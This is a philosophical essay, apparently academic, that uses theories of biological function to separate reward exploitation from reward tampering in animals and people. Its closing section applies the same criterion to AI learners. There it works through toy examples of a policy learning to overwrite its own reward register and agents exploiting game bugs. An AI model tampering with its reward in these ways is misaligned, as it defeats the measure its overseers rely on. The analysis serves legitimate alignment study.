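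| Cocaine | The drug keeps released dopamine from being cleared | Not entirely | The prolonged dopamine | Tampering |
| Opioid | The drug quietens neurons that hold dopamine neurons back | No | The drug's action in the brain | Tampering |
| Electrode | Current fires the neurons | No | The current | Tampering |

If gulls sit on eggs only because of an innate response, no reward signal strengthened the behavior, so a gull sitting on a dummy egg is neither exploiting reward nor tampering with it. If sitting on eggs is rewarding, the gull's eyes, skin and evaluator all respond to the dummy egg as they would to a real one.

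Saccharin binds to the tongue's sweet receptors, so the signal starts where it would with sugar. The selected-effect criterion would classify a laser that fired the same taste cells differently, because the cells would respond without detecting anything on the tongue. The previous criterion, whether a reward bypasses the senses, could not separate these two cases.

Someone who drinks an ordinary sugary drink is exploiting reward, because the taste and the energy are both real and the drink, though new, acts through an old biological route. Any caffeine in it has to be judged separately, because caffeine acts on receptors in the brain. The mice that licked an empty spout to get sugar in their stomachs were also exploiting reward, because their guts detected the sugar in the usual way.

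Morphine is a harder case because it resembles saccharin. Saccharin activates a receptor that usually responds to sugar, and morphine activates one that usually responds to the body's own opioids. But the receptors have different functions. Selection preserved sweet receptors because they detected something useful about food from outside the body, whereas opioid receptors in the brain carry messages between the body's own cells. Saccharin therefore gives the evaluator a false cue, while morphine imitates a message inside the system that processes such cues, producing extra dopamine without anything for the senses to detect.

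Cochlear implants show that "route" can't mean an exact sequence of body parts, because someone who hears through one is using a route that no ancestor had. Millikan describes many functions as relations. The chameleon's mechanism makes its skin match its background, whatever that is, and the ear makes activity in a nerve depend on sound. The implant restores that relation. Han and colleagues broke the corresponding relation in mice when they stimulated the vagus nerve with a laser, which made it fire whether or not there was food in the gut.

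This more generous reading also allows for a harmless electrode in the reward circuit. Suppose a rat has lost its sense of taste, and engineers connect an electrode to a sensor that detects sugar on its tongue. If the current rises and falls with the sugar as the normal signal would, the electrode is closer to a cochlear implant than to Olds's lever. Under this criterion, tampering occurs when the signal no longer depends on what it used to depend on, whether or not an electrode is involved.

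### Does cocaine tamper only in part?

Cocaine is the hardest case in the table to classify because it prolongs a signal that something else started. When someone on cocaine eats a fig, any burst of dopamine arises in the normal way, and the drug acts only afterwards, when the dopamine should be disappearing.

Clearing dopamine is part of the normal route too. A brief signal strengthens whatever the animal has just done. If dopamine stayed high for many minutes after every fig, it could strengthen unrelated behaviour, and the size of the signal would carry less information about the fig. Hunger also makes a fig more rewarding, but by changing the evaluator's response, as it did in the animal's ancestors, whereas cocaine changes the signal after the evaluator has responded.

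Taking cocaine is tampering, but eating the fig is not. Eating it triggers the signal in the normal way, although the person learns more from it than usual. Taking cocaine becomes a habit because the drug blocks dopamine reuptake, including reuptake of the background dopamine that is present without any fig.

Sometimes a single behaviour does both. Suppose that drinking sugar water strengthens a habit by 1 unit. An experimenter could raise this to 1.5 by adding an electrode that always contributes 0.5, or by adding cocaine that multiplies the sugar's effect by 1.5. (To keep the example simple, assume that this cocaine has no effect without the sugar.)

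| What the drinker gets | Sugar with electrode | Sugar with cocaine |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sugar only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Electrode or cocaine only | 0.5 | 0 |

With the electrode, a third of the reinforcement (0.5 of 1.5) comes by the abnormal route. With cocaine, the reinforcement can't be divided into shares this way, because the extra 0.5 requires both the drug and the sugar. Removing the drug takes away 0.5 and removing the sugar takes away all 1.5, so the two losses add up to more than the total.

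The criterion therefore draws a line between routes, but a behaviour can be partly on each side of it. The drinker would have learned less without the cocaine, and this extra learning came from tampering, but we can't always say what fraction of the habit came from tampering.

Philosophers of function tolerate this kind of vagueness elsewhere. *Biofunctions* leaves open how much an effect must have helped before it counts as a function. "Nature has many important joints," Millikan writes, "but these joints are seldom clean." *Biological functions and dysfunctions* (2024) treats functions as dispositions that selection favoured, and argues that this explains how traits can be dysfunctional to different degrees.

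A weak electrode still gets a clear verdict. If a tiny current reinforces lever pressing only slightly, the pressing is weakly reinforced tampering.

### When learning and evolution conflict

When a rat learns to press a lever that sends current through an electrode in its brain, delivering current becomes the learned function of pressing. The current excites a circuit that evolved to strengthen behaviour that brought food, water, mates and other useful things. If the rat keeps pressing while it starves, its behaviour serves the learned function but not the evolved one.

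Some philosophers reject Garson's generalized theory because it allows conflicts like this, in which one behaviour is both functional and dysfunctional. Garson thinks such conflicts are interesting and not a problem for his theory, just as a theory of belief should allow people to hold contradictory beliefs. The traditional theory also allows conflicts. For example, sexual aggression in water striders may help individual males breed while harming the group.

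Garson's reply is enough here, because the criterion uses evolutionary history to identify the normal route and learning history to identify what reinforced the rat's pressing. It does not have to decide whether the pressing is functional overall. The evolved function may still be hard to determine, and Kern argues that some cases of addiction have no single answer.

Learning can conflict with evolution without any tampering. Artiga imagines a mouse called Natasha that eats blackberries after acid rain has fallen on them. She gets sick and avoids blackberries from then on, although they are the most nutritious fruit in her diet. Her brain has followed its evolved rule of avoiding foods that smell like one that made her sick. The rule evolved because it kept mice from eating poison, but here it only deprives her of food. Artiga calls this mislearning. Natasha has not tampered with anything,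 since the illness was real and her body detected it in the normal way. A hungry rat that learns to drink saccharin in place of sugar also mislearns without tampering.

Learning history alone would not distinguish food from current. Artiga suggests that trial-and-error learning evolved to follow the rule "do whatever gets reinforced". Eric follows it when the lever brings food, and Olds's rats followed it when the lever brought current. Artiga allows that being reinforced might just mean that the brain releases a certain chemical. In that case, pressing for current fully satisfies the rule. To see anything wrong with it, we have to know what caused the chemical's release when selection was shaping the circuit.

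We could tell from evolutionary history alone that the current reaches the dopamine neurons by an abnormal route, but not whether the animal's behaviour delivers it. For example, one rat's presses could deliver identical pulses to itself and a second rat, whatever the second rat is doing. The signal would be abnormal in both rats, but only the first would have learned a behaviour that persists because it delivers the current.

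(The second rat might come to repeat something it was doing when a pulse arrived, such as turning round. That would not be tampering, because turning round doesn't deliver the current. To count as tampering, a behaviour must actually change the signal, and not just happen at the same time.)

### Why the learner needs no idea of reward

None of this requires the rat to know about dopamine, the electrode or its own brain. The normal route depends on what happened to the rat's ancestors, and the reinforcement depends on what happened when the rat pressed the lever. Artiga's account of learned functions does not use mental representations.

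Garson and Papineau explain representation in terms of functions. In their example, activity in the rat's connection for red things represents something edible, because the behaviour it causes succeeds only when there is food. This explanation would be circular if an animal had to represent a goal before its behaviour could have a function. On their view, the rat represents food but not reward. A non-modelling learner can therefore have some simple representations and still tamper with its reward without knowing it.

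The functions also don't depend on what an observer thinks. Olds expected his lever to deliver current, and Eric's imaginary experimenter expects food, but neither expectation affects how the criterion classifies the case. Garson insists that functions in general are independent of observers, because otherwise they could not be facts about nature that help explain minds.

The criterion needs a small addition to cover people who plan. Someone who has read about cocaine and buys it for the first time has not yet learned anything from the drug, so reinforcement can't explain the purchase. Millikan's theory covers this case because she argues that a conscious intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends. We can then classify a plan by the route through which it is meant to change the reward signal. Portenoy's patient was tampering even the first time she tried to increase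 the current from her stimulator. The neuroscientist who orders cheesecake to raise her dopamine is only exploiting reward, because her plan relies on the normal route.

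## When does the criterion give no clear answer?

To apply the selected-effect criterion, we have to describe what happened while selection was preserving a reward circuit. An accurate description can be narrow or broad, and the choice can change the answer. For a few rewards, including alcohol and catnip, it is also unclear what happened.

### Three descriptions of one circuit

The philosopher Karen Neander used antelopes to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a mutation alters an antelope's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The antelope takes up more oxygen, which lets it live higher up a mountain and so leave more young. *Functional Indeterminacy, Addiction, and the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis* (Kern, 2025) uses this example to show that one evolutionary history can fit several accounts of what a trait is for. The new haemoglobin could be for taking up oxygen,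 for living at altitude or for leaving more young. The antelopes favoured by selection did all three, so their history doesn't determine which one the haemoglobin is for.

Reward circuits present a similar choice. Suppose a hungry rat tries a new fruit that is sweeter than expected. The rat's dopamine neurons fire, which strengthens whatever the rat has just done, signals that the fruit was better than expected, and helps bring the rat back to something nourishing. These effects usually occurred together in the rat's ancestors, but saccharin or electrical current can produce some of them without the others.

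| What the circuit might be for | New fruit | Saccharin | Electrode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening recent behaviour | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Registering that a sensed reward was better than expected | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Guiding the animal to things that help it survive and breed | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |

If the circuit's function is to strengthen recent behaviour, it performs that function when an electrode stimulates it. If its function is to guide the animal to real benefits, saccharin and the electrode both make it fail. Only the description in the middle row separates the two, as the criterion does, and a critic could reasonably suspect that we chose that description because it matches the criterion.

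The criterion can be partly defended because it depends on how the signal arose, not only on the circuit's function. A circuit that strengthened behaviour at random moments would have been useless, so anyone explaining why selection kept the circuit has to mention the senses, even if they prefer the description in the top row.

But the answer also depends on how broadly we describe the route. "Something made the dopamine neurons fire" covers every occasion on which the circuit helped an ancestor, but it also covers the electrode. "The tongue detected sugar from a fruit" covers many of those occasions but excludes honey.

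We can choose between descriptions by asking what could change without making the circuit less useful. The circuit would still be useful if honey replaced fruit, but not if the signal stopped depending on the senses. This test rules out descriptions that are much too broad or much too narrow, but it doesn't explain why the criterion leaves out the energy in the sugar, which also had to be there for the circuit to help. Leaving it out is a reasonable decision about what "tampering" should mean, but it doesn't follow from the history of selection.

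### What does a prediction error represent?

Another approach is to ask what the dopamine signal represents. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that it represents something about another representation, the animal's estimate of how much reward an action brings on average. This prediction error signal represents how far the estimate differs from the animal's current feedback. It is also an instruction to raise or lower the estimate in proportion.

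This fits the blocking experiment by Steinberg and colleagues. The sugar was exactly as good as the rats expected, so the signal from the laser was false, but it still worked as an instruction and strengthened their behaviour in the usual way.

The account works less neatly for an electrode that acts earlier in the chain. The current that Conover and Shizgal used seems to imitate a signal of how good something is, which the brain may then compare with what it expected. Suppose a rat expects a reward of 2 and the current imitates a reward of 5. The prediction error is 5 − 2 = 3. On Shea's account this prediction error is correct, because the feedback exceeds the estimate by 3, and the mistake is in the feedback itself.

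Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, give a different account, in which a prediction error represents the discrepancy between a prediction and the state of affairs it predicts. They are writing about predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. If we extend their account to reward, the error of 3 is false, because nothing in the world was better than the rat expected.

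So two careful accounts conflict over the same pulse of current. This would probably not trouble Pain and Mann, who think that scientists use several notions of representation for different purposes and that philosophers should describe them all instead of picking one. But the conflict does mean that we can't settle the function of reward circuits just by asking what their signals represent.

Philosophers face a similar choice about pleasure. Carruthers, in *On Valence*, compares the view that the pleasantness of an experience is a command, "more of this!", with the view that it represents something as good for survival and reproduction. A command can't be false, so on the first view there is nothing inaccurate about enjoying an electrode. On the view that Carruthers prefers, even the pleasure of saccharin is inaccurate. (This is about felt pleasure, which Robinson and Berridge distinguish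 from what dopamine does.)

Some of these cases may have no right answer. Bergman argues that some representations have no definite content, and that we can accept this in theories based on function, as we accept vague words. Some men are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs marks where baldness begins. Similarly, the exact content of a dopamine burst could be indefinite even if an electrode clearly changes how the burst arises.

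### Do our values settle it?

Kern argues that where evolutionary history allows more than one description, people choose between them according to their values. Kern is criticizing Jerome Wakefield's influential account of mental disorder, which defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. In Wakefield's view, society's standards determine whether a condition is harmful, but whether it is a dysfunction is a matter of evolutionary fact.

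Kern thinks addiction blurs this division in several ways. Some brain changes in addiction resemble those in ordinary habit formation, which selection presumably favoured. Addiction also comes in degrees, just as some tumours are neither clearly cancerous nor clearly harmless, so someone has to decide where it begins. And if a new drug acts on a circuit that is otherwise working well, it is debatable whether anything in the person has failed. In such cases, attitudes to the drug, such as people's stronger disapproval of methamphetamine than of caffeine, may influence the diagnosis.

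Kern suspects that we often can't use natural selection to determine whether heavy gambling or internet use is dysfunctional. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants biology alone to define addiction, but less of a problem for the criterion, which addresses a narrower question. A win reaches the reward circuit through the gambler's eyes and ears, so the criterion classifies gambling as exploiting reward, whether or not a psychiatrist would call the habit an illness. Society's attitudes to caffeine and methamphetamine don't matter to the criterion either, because they have no effect on where either drug acts.

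Values could still affect how much detail someone includes in the normal route. A brewer and a temperance campaigner, for example, might describe the same history differently. But each would have to defend their description by showing what made the circuit useful to our ancestors, and evidence can count against either description.

### Is the function the nearest effect?

In *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, Fagerberg and Garson deny that we can freely choose which description to use. A heart pumps, which circulates blood, which keeps the animal alive. They argue that only pumping, the most immediate of these effects, is the heart's function, and that circulating blood is the function of the whole circulatory system.

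One of their arguments is that different parts of the body are supposed to do different things. If keeping the animal alive were a function of the heart, it would also be a function of the liver and the lungs. They also argue that if every part of an engine had the function of making the car go, every part would be failing when the car broke down, and a mechanic couldn't use that to decide which one to replace. Similarly, doctors don't say that a woman's ovaries are malfunctioning when blocked fallopian tubes prevent her from conceiving.

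On this view, guiding an animal to what is good for it can't be the function of its dopamine neurons, because too many other parts of the body contribute to that. This rules out the description under which saccharin and electrodes are equally bad. But it seems at first to support the description under which nothing is wrong with an electrode, because a dopamine neuron's most immediate effect is to release dopamine, and the electrode's current makes it release plenty.

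Fagerberg and Garson have an answer to this, although they don't discuss electrodes. Many traits have what Neander called a response function: they are supposed to produce an effect in response to a particular signal. A toaster is supposed to heat its coils when someone has plugged it in and pressed the lever. It fails if the coils stay cold then, or if they heat up while it is unplugged. Likewise, a reward circuit could fail by releasing dopamine when the animal has sensed nothing to cause it.

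Whether the current causes a failure depends on which part of the circuit we examine. Fagerberg and Garson describe the function of a motor neuron as releasing its chemical messenger when activated. If a dopamine neuron has the same kind of function, it responds correctly when current activates it. We find a failure only in the larger system that runs from the sense organs through the evaluator to the dopamine neurons. That system is supposed to release dopamine in response to what the animal has sensed, but the current makes it release dopamine without that sensory input.

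An electrode can make a reward system fail even though every neuron in it is working. Cocaine, by contrast, makes particular parts fail, because it blocks the proteins that clear dopamine away. Whether saccharin makes sweet receptors fail depends on whether they are supposed to respond only to sugar or to any molecule that fits them.

The problem of description is therefore smaller, but it remains. We no longer have to choose between "releasing dopamine" and "promoting survival" as descriptions, but we still have to find out which inputs each part evolved to respond to. Fagerberg and Garson accept that this makes it much harder to tell whether a system is working properly, and they count it as a strength of their view, presumably because living systems are that complicated.

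Kern objects that some fields, including evolutionary psychiatry, need to ascribe more distant functions to explain what they study. Kern also suspects that the argument from repairs reflects a value, since it favours whatever description is most useful to a doctor. Kern may be right about this. The criterion serves a similar practical purpose, finding the step at which something interfered, so a theory that suits a mechanic suits it well. But this doesn't prove that distant functions don't exist.

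### A broken circuit or a strange input?

Kern points out that it would be useless for a drug to hijack a mechanism that didn't work. This raises the question of whether a drug makes a reward circuit malfunction or gives a normally working circuit an abnormal input.

Neuroskeptic's *Mental Disorder in a Healthy Brain* retells Wakefield's comparison of addiction to a gosling that imprints on a fox. A newly hatched gosling learns to follow the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother. If it sees a fox first, it ignores its mother and follows foxes. Its brain has done what goose brains evolved to do, and a gosling that failed to imprint on the fox would have a faulty brain. Wakefield still argues that the fox-follower has a disorder, because its behaviour will stay abnormal even in a normal environment with its mother nearby. He thinks addiction can likewise be a mental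 disorder in a healthy brain, with new drugs and activities in place of the fox.

The neuroscientist Marc Lewis sees addiction as ordinary learning that has gone unusually deep because the goal was so attractive, not as a disorder. *What Is Wrong with the Brains of Addicts?* (Henden and Gjelsvik, 2016) sets out his argument. Lewis accepts that addiction changes the brain, for example by making the connections between neurons sparser in a region involved in self-control. But he says that similar changes occur when someone becomes absorbed in a sport or falls in love, and that those caused by addiction can reverse over several months of abstinence.

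Henden and Gjelsvik answer that the lack of a sharp line between love and addiction doesn't show that addiction is healthy. Heaps of sand exist even though there is no exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap. They add that a mechanism could fail to do what it evolved to do even if its tissue looked normal. If so, showing that addiction resembles ordinary learning would not settle whether anything had gone wrong.

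The philosopher Neil Levy takes almost the opposite position to Wakefield's. He accepts that drugs cause dysfunction in the brain but denies that addiction is a brain disease. He considers a dysfunction a disease only if it would do harm in almost any environment the person could easily be in. Some addicted people have a safe, reliable supply of their drug and come to no harm, so he attributes much of the harm of addiction to social conditions.

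Wakefield (2013), in *Addiction, the concept of disorder, and pathways to harm*, replies with counterexamples. A New Yorker's pollen allergy is a disorder even if moving to Arizona would cure the symptoms, and so is an Arizonan's snake phobia, even if moving to New York would make it harmless. Levy says that such moves are too burdensome to count as easy. Wakefield objects that nearly any social change would then be too burdensome as well, so Levy's condition would rule out almost nothing.

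Burdman (2025), in *On the Grounds for Calling Addiction a Disease*, identifies psychological dysfunction as the crux of the dispute. Its main sign is that addicted people have less control over their behaviour than we would expect. Researchers have no unified explanation of this reduced control, but Burdman thinks we may be justified in calling it a dysfunction anyway.

Fagerberg and Garson consider a version of the gosling example in which the bird imprints on a porcupine, and ask which part of the bird, if any, is dysfunctional. The imprinting mechanism stored an image of the first large moving thing, as it should. The image then makes the gosling follow porcupines, which is arguably what an image of a porcupine is for. They suspect we see a disorder mainly because following a porcupine is dangerous. If the gosling had imprinted on a kind person who fed it for many years, we might be less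 sure that anything was wrong with it, although its brain would have made the same mistake.

Whoever is right about the gosling, it is a poor model for an electrode. It saw the fox with its own eyes and its brain processed the image as usual, so it resembles a gull sitting on a plaster egg. The case would be more like an electrode if an experimenter had used current to put the image of a fox into the gosling's brain. Wakefield's comparison therefore suits gambling better than heroin. He applies it to both because he is asking how addiction can be a disorder, not how the reward signal arose.

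Applying the criterion doesn't require settling this dispute over what counts as a malfunction. A circuit can malfunction without tampering, as it would if a tumour made dopamine neurons fire at random. An electrode can reinforce lever pressing in a rat even when none of its neurons are damaged. Some would call that a malfunction of the whole system and others would call it a normal response to a strange input, but both can agree that the current reached the neurons by an abnormal route.

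### Alcohol and ripe fruit

Alcohol is harder to classify because part of its reward may be very old. The biologist Robert Dudley proposes that primates evolved an attraction to alcohol because it helped them find food. Yeasts turn some of the sugar in ripe fruit into alcohol, which evaporates and spreads through the forest. An animal that followed the smell would often reach ripe fruit, and the alcohol would provide some calories. Dudley suggests that alcohol may also have stimulated the appetite, so the animal ate more before its competitors arrived.

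There is good evidence that our ancestors consumed alcohol long before anyone brewed it. In 2015, Matthew Carrigan and colleagues reconstructed ancient versions of ADH4, an enzyme that breaks down alcohol in the mouth and stomach. They found that a single mutation about 10 million years ago made the enzyme around 40 times better at breaking down ethanol, the alcohol in drinks. The mutation occurred in an ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees and gorillas, perhaps when apes began spending more time on the ground, where they could eat fallen, fermenting fruit.

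In 2025, Aleksey Maro, Dudley and colleagues reported that the fruit wild chimpanzees eat in Uganda and Ivory Coast contains only about 0.31 per cent alcohol by weight. But a chimpanzee eats roughly 4.5 kilograms of it a day, so it takes in about 14 grams of alcohol, as much as in a standard American drink, and it weighs considerably less than most people.

These findings make regular exposure to alcohol likely, but they don't show that chimpanzees seek it out, since an animal that came only for the ripe fruit would consume alcohol too. The anthropologist Katharine Milton has objected that wild primates generally prefer ripe fruit to overripe fruit, which tends to contain more alcohol. An enzyme that breaks down alcohol early in digestion is better evidence that too much alcohol was harmful than that its effects on the brain were useful.

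Whether drinking alcohol counts as tampering depends on which of its effects we mean. If Dudley is right about the smell, a person drawn to a drink by its smell is responding to an old cue through the nose, which is the normal route. But the alcohol that reaches the brain affects several kinds of receptor and raises dopamine without going through the senses. That would be part of the normal route only if the effect itself had helped our ancestors, for example by making them eat more fruit. If it was a by-product, drinking for the effect on the brain is tampering, however long primates have been doing it.

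The chimpanzee figures make a by-product more plausible, though they don't prove it. The animals consume their 14 grams over a day, along with several kilograms of fruit, so their blood probably contains little alcohol at any moment. Selection would have had less chance to act on alcohol's effects in the brain than on its smell. A person who drinks several glasses of whisky in an evening may be exploiting an ancient attraction when the smell draws them to the drink, and tampering with reward once the alcohol reaches the brain. As with nicotine and intestinal worms, better evidence about the past could change the judgement that this is tampering.

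### Catnip and mosquitoes

A cat that rubs its face on catnip and rolls about looks much like an animal on a drug. In 2021, Reiko Uenoyama and colleagues studied cats' response to catnip and to silver vine, an Asian plant with a similar effect. After cats smelled the active chemical from silver vine, the level of a natural opioid in their blood rose. Cats rubbed less when the researchers gave them a drug that blocks opioid receptors.

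The same chemical also repels mosquitoes, and Uenoyama and colleagues found that fewer landed on cats that had rubbed against the leaves. Captive leopards, jaguars and lynx also responded to the chemical, so the behaviour may go back to a distant common ancestor. The researchers suggest that it evolved because it protected cats from bites, which would be especially useful to a hunter that has to lie still.

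If cats find catnip rewarding because rubbing against such plants helped their ancestors, much as eating food did, then a cat rolling in catnip is neither exploiting reward nor tampering with it. This would be surprising, because the cat seems to gain nothing but a strange sort of pleasure.

The evidence that rubbing against these plants protects cats is better than the evidence that the behaviour evolved for that reason. Nobody has shown that cats that rubbed against the plants had more offspring. The chemical might instead resemble something else that cats evolved to smell. In that case it would be a false cue, and the cat would be exploiting reward, as a rat does when it drinks saccharin.

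Catnip is not a case of tampering under either history. The cat's nose detects the chemical and its brain releases its own opioids in response, whereas morphine acts on opioid receptors without a sensory signal. Catnip looks most like a drug because it involves the opioid system, but that involvement is a poor guide to whether something counts as tampering.

### Caffeine in nectar

The nectar of coffee and citrus flowers contains small amounts of caffeine. In 2013, Geraldine Wright and colleagues trained honeybees to associate a flower's scent with sugar water. A day later, three times as many bees remembered the scent if the sugar water had contained caffeine at levels like those in nectar. These levels were too low for the bitterness to put bees off. The caffeine seems to have acted on neurons that bees use to remember smells.

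This could help a plant, because a bee that remembers the scent is more likely to return with pollen from another flower of the same kind. So the caffeine may well have a selected function for the plant, but the normal route in a bee depends on what helped bees.

Caffeine may not help bees, even if it improves their memory for good flowers. In 2015, Margaret Couvillon and colleagues found that bees returned more often to caffeinated sugar water and did more of the dances that direct other bees to food, as if the sugar water were better than it was. The researchers estimated that this could leave a colony with less honey. If so, bees respond to caffeine because of how their neurons happen to work, and plants exploit that response.

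This case is also unclear because the criterion is whether a behaviour changes the reward signal. Caffeine seems to act later, on what the bee learns from the signal, so strictly the criterion doesn't apply. But caffeine's effect is close to that of cocaine in sugar water, which makes the drinker learn more from the same sugar, and it would be arbitrary to treat the two drugs differently because one acts a step later.

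If we extend the criterion to the learning that follows the signal, the answer depends on whether bees with this response to caffeine did better in the past than bees without it. If so, the extra memory belongs to the normal route. Otherwise it comes from tampering, because the bee gets the caffeine through its own visits and keeps visiting partly because of it. The sugar in the nectar is an ordinary reward in both cases.

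### A rat with no past

The criterion depends on a history of selection, which a creature without ancestors would lack. If molecules in a swamp formed by chance an exact copy of one of Olds's rats, with an electrode in its brain and a lever beside it, the copy would press the lever as eagerly as the original. But selection would never have preserved the copy's reward circuit, so there would be no normal route for the current to bypass. According to the criterion, the original rat would be tampering with reward and the copy would not, even though no examination could tell them apart.

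After a few presses, the copy would have some history, and the current would explain why it kept pressing. That would answer the question about reinforcement but not the one about the route.

Millikan accepts that a heart made by chance would have no function. Garson goes further in *Putting History Back into Mechanisms*, arguing that such a heart would not even have a mechanism for pumping, because mechanisms have functions and functions need a history. Someone who holds this view can say that the two rats differ as a genuine banknote differs from a perfect forgery.

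Many people find it hard to accept that a thing's function depends on its history, and some would rather look for function in how the thing is arranged now. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana objects that evolution explains how hearts came to exist but not what about them makes them for pumping. John suggests that a thing has a purpose if the shortest way to describe it is as the best means to some end. For example, if pieces of driftwood happened to wash up in a pile and fit together into a perfect sphere, saying so would take far fewer words than describing the shape of every piece.

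By this standard the copied rat's brain could be for finding food, whatever its origin. But it is unclear how much of the scene to describe. If we consider only the brain, the current looks like interference. If we include the wire and the lever, the shortest description of the whole may be that it delivers current when the rat presses. The electrode would then serve the system's purpose, which is the same wrong answer we got from the experimenter's expectations. Steve also worries that the shortest description may depend on what the observer already knows.

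Other theories of function are also meant to work without history. Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, argues that the main ones implicitly depend on it. One theory defines a function by what is typical of a species, and another by what would help an animal in its natural habitat. Garson thinks that both "typical" and "natural habitat" refer to the past. Conley (2025), in *Functions and History*, replies that this misinterprets the theories, so the question is still open. Even if those theories can work without history, what is typical is a poor guide to tampering, because electrodes were typical in the laboratory that put one in every rat.

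A more modest reply is to admit that the criterion gives no answer for the copy, and to say only that the copy is doing what would be tampering in an ordinary rat. This is enough for most practical purposes, since anyone who wants to predict the copy's behaviour can rely on what experimenters have learned from real rats. But the comparison doesn't make the copy's own pressing a case of tampering.

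No actual rat came together in a swamp, so the objection barely weakens the criterion for animals. The problem also wouldn't last if the copy escaped from its lever and bred. Its descendants would inherit reward circuits that had helped their parents find food. After enough generations of selection, they would have a normal route that an electrode could bypass.

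## Does the criterion work for artificial learners?

We can apply the selected-effect criterion to computer programs by using the designer's purpose and the training history in place of natural selection, since programs have no ancestors. A program's evaluator usually has a designer who meant it to measure something, and that purpose determines the normal route by which the reward signal is supposed to arise. The training history can show what reinforced a learned behaviour, which gives us the behaviour's function.

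### Functions and goals from training

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that training gives functions to parts of a program much as natural selection gives them to parts of an animal. A program in training produces outputs, gets feedback, and keeps or changes its internal settings in response. The settings that last are kept because of their effects, and Butlin takes producing those effects to be their function.

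As with Garson's theory, an effect can't count as a thing's function just because it helps the thing last. Otherwise, a gas leak that poisons anyone who tries to repair it would have the function of poisoning people. Butlin follows Shea in accepting natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of functions, because both build complex systems that reliably bring about particular outcomes.

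On Butlin's account, a goal belongs to a whole program and requires a special kind of training. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned by comparing its label for each picture with the correct one. Its settings have functions, but its answers didn't affect which picture came next, so it could not learn to give an answer for the sake of a later reward. A program that learned to play Atari games could learn to act for later rewards. It received only the screen and the score, and an algorithm called Q-learning assigned credit for points to the earlier moves that had led to them. Butlin concludes that the Atari program has a goal and AlexNet does not.

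On this account, two programs that behave identically can differ in their goals. The Atari program keeps its goal even if engineers stop it from learning after training. A second program trained to copy the first one's moves from a record does not have that goal, because nothing in its training depended on where the moves led. A language model that has learned only to predict the next word of existing text also lacks a goal, because its predictions never changed the text that followed. Many language models later go through reinforcement learning, which could give them goals.

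### What an evaluator is for

If the designer's purpose sets the normal route, the boat gridworld is a simple case of gaming, because the scoring code works as written. Everitt and colleagues mention a harder case, a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through certain sequences of ordinary moves. A capable program could use the bug to set its score directly. The game would allow every move, but the score would change without going through its scoring rules, so this would be tampering.

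In experiments on tampering, the experimenter often builds the means of tampering on purpose, as Olds did with his lever. So we have to separate what the score is meant to measure from what the experimenter expects the program to do. If someone puts a reset button on a cleaning robot's dirt meter to see whether the robot will press it, the meter is still meant to measure dirt.

Designers can also be vague about what a reward should measure. If one engineer wants users' ratings to measure how pleased they are and another wants them to measure how useful the answers were, the two may disagree about whether a flattering chatbot has broken the ratings as a measure. A rat has only one evolutionary history, though it is harder to discover than an engineer's purpose.

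Some programs' evaluators do have a history of selection. Singh and colleagues describe evolution as a search for a good reward function, and a programmer can run such a search on a computer. We could then ask which inputs helped earlier versions of the evaluator succeed, as we would for an animal.

### A policy that overwrites its reward

Suppose a program can either do a task, for which the evaluator pays 1, or write a 10 into its own reward register, the place in memory that holds its reward. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do, has a single adjustable number, θ, and it overwrites the register with probability

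p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

A standard training rule multiplies the reward by the slope of the logarithm of the probability of whatever the program just did. If it overwrote the register, this pushes θ up by 10(1 − p). If it did the task, this pushes θ down by p, which makes the task a little more likely next time. The average push is

p × 10(1 − p) − (1 − p) × p = 9p(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, this is 2.25. With a step size of 0.1, θ rises from 0 to 0.225, and p rises from 0.5 to about 0.56. Repeating the calculation gives the following:

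| Updates | Chance of overwriting (p) | Average push on θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The program's whole policy is one number, which doesn't represent reward, the register or the evaluator. Even so, the program ends up overwriting the register almost every time. Its designer meant only the evaluator to write there, so the 10 that strengthened this choice arrived by an abnormal route, which makes the overwriting tampering.

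It does this without having a goal, by Butlin's standard. A repeated choice among options that never change the situation is called a bandit problem, and Butlin holds that programs that only solve such problems are not generally agents. So the criterion doesn't require Butlin's account of goals, only the weaker claim that a learned tendency has a function.

The program first has to try overwriting by chance. If p starts at 0.001, the average push is only 0.009, and p takes about 1,100 updates to reach 0.5. Turner's exception also depends on an early accident.

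A program that learns from sequences of actions can learn to reach the register in several steps. Suppose it has to open a terminal, open a file and then change a number, and only the last step gives a reward, of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning eventually assigns a value of 10 to changing the number, 0.9 × 10 = 9 to opening the file, and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 to opening the terminal. If the intended task gives a reward of 1, the program learns to open the terminal instead, although that step gives no reward itself.

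### Cutting one link

To find out which effect of a program's behaviour reinforced it, we can cut one causal link and retrain the program from the start. If we block the program in the register example from writing to the register, overwriting earns a reward of 0 and the task still earns 1. The average push becomes −p(1 − p), or −0.25 at p = 0.5, and the program learns to do the task, which shows that the effect on the register had reinforced overwriting.

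The program must be retrained after engineers protect the register. A frozen program would keep trying to overwrite it, because it can't learn that doing so no longer brings reward. Olds and Milner only had to switch off the current, because their rats were still learning.

The result is harder to interpret when either effect alone would have been enough. Suppose a program can either do nothing or run a script that finishes the task, which earns a reward of 1, and also adds 9 to the register.

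| What the script can affect | Reward for running it | Average push at p = 0.5 | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and register | 10 | 2.50 | To run the script |
| Task only | 1 | 0.25 | To run the script |
| Register only | 9 | 2.25 | To run the script |

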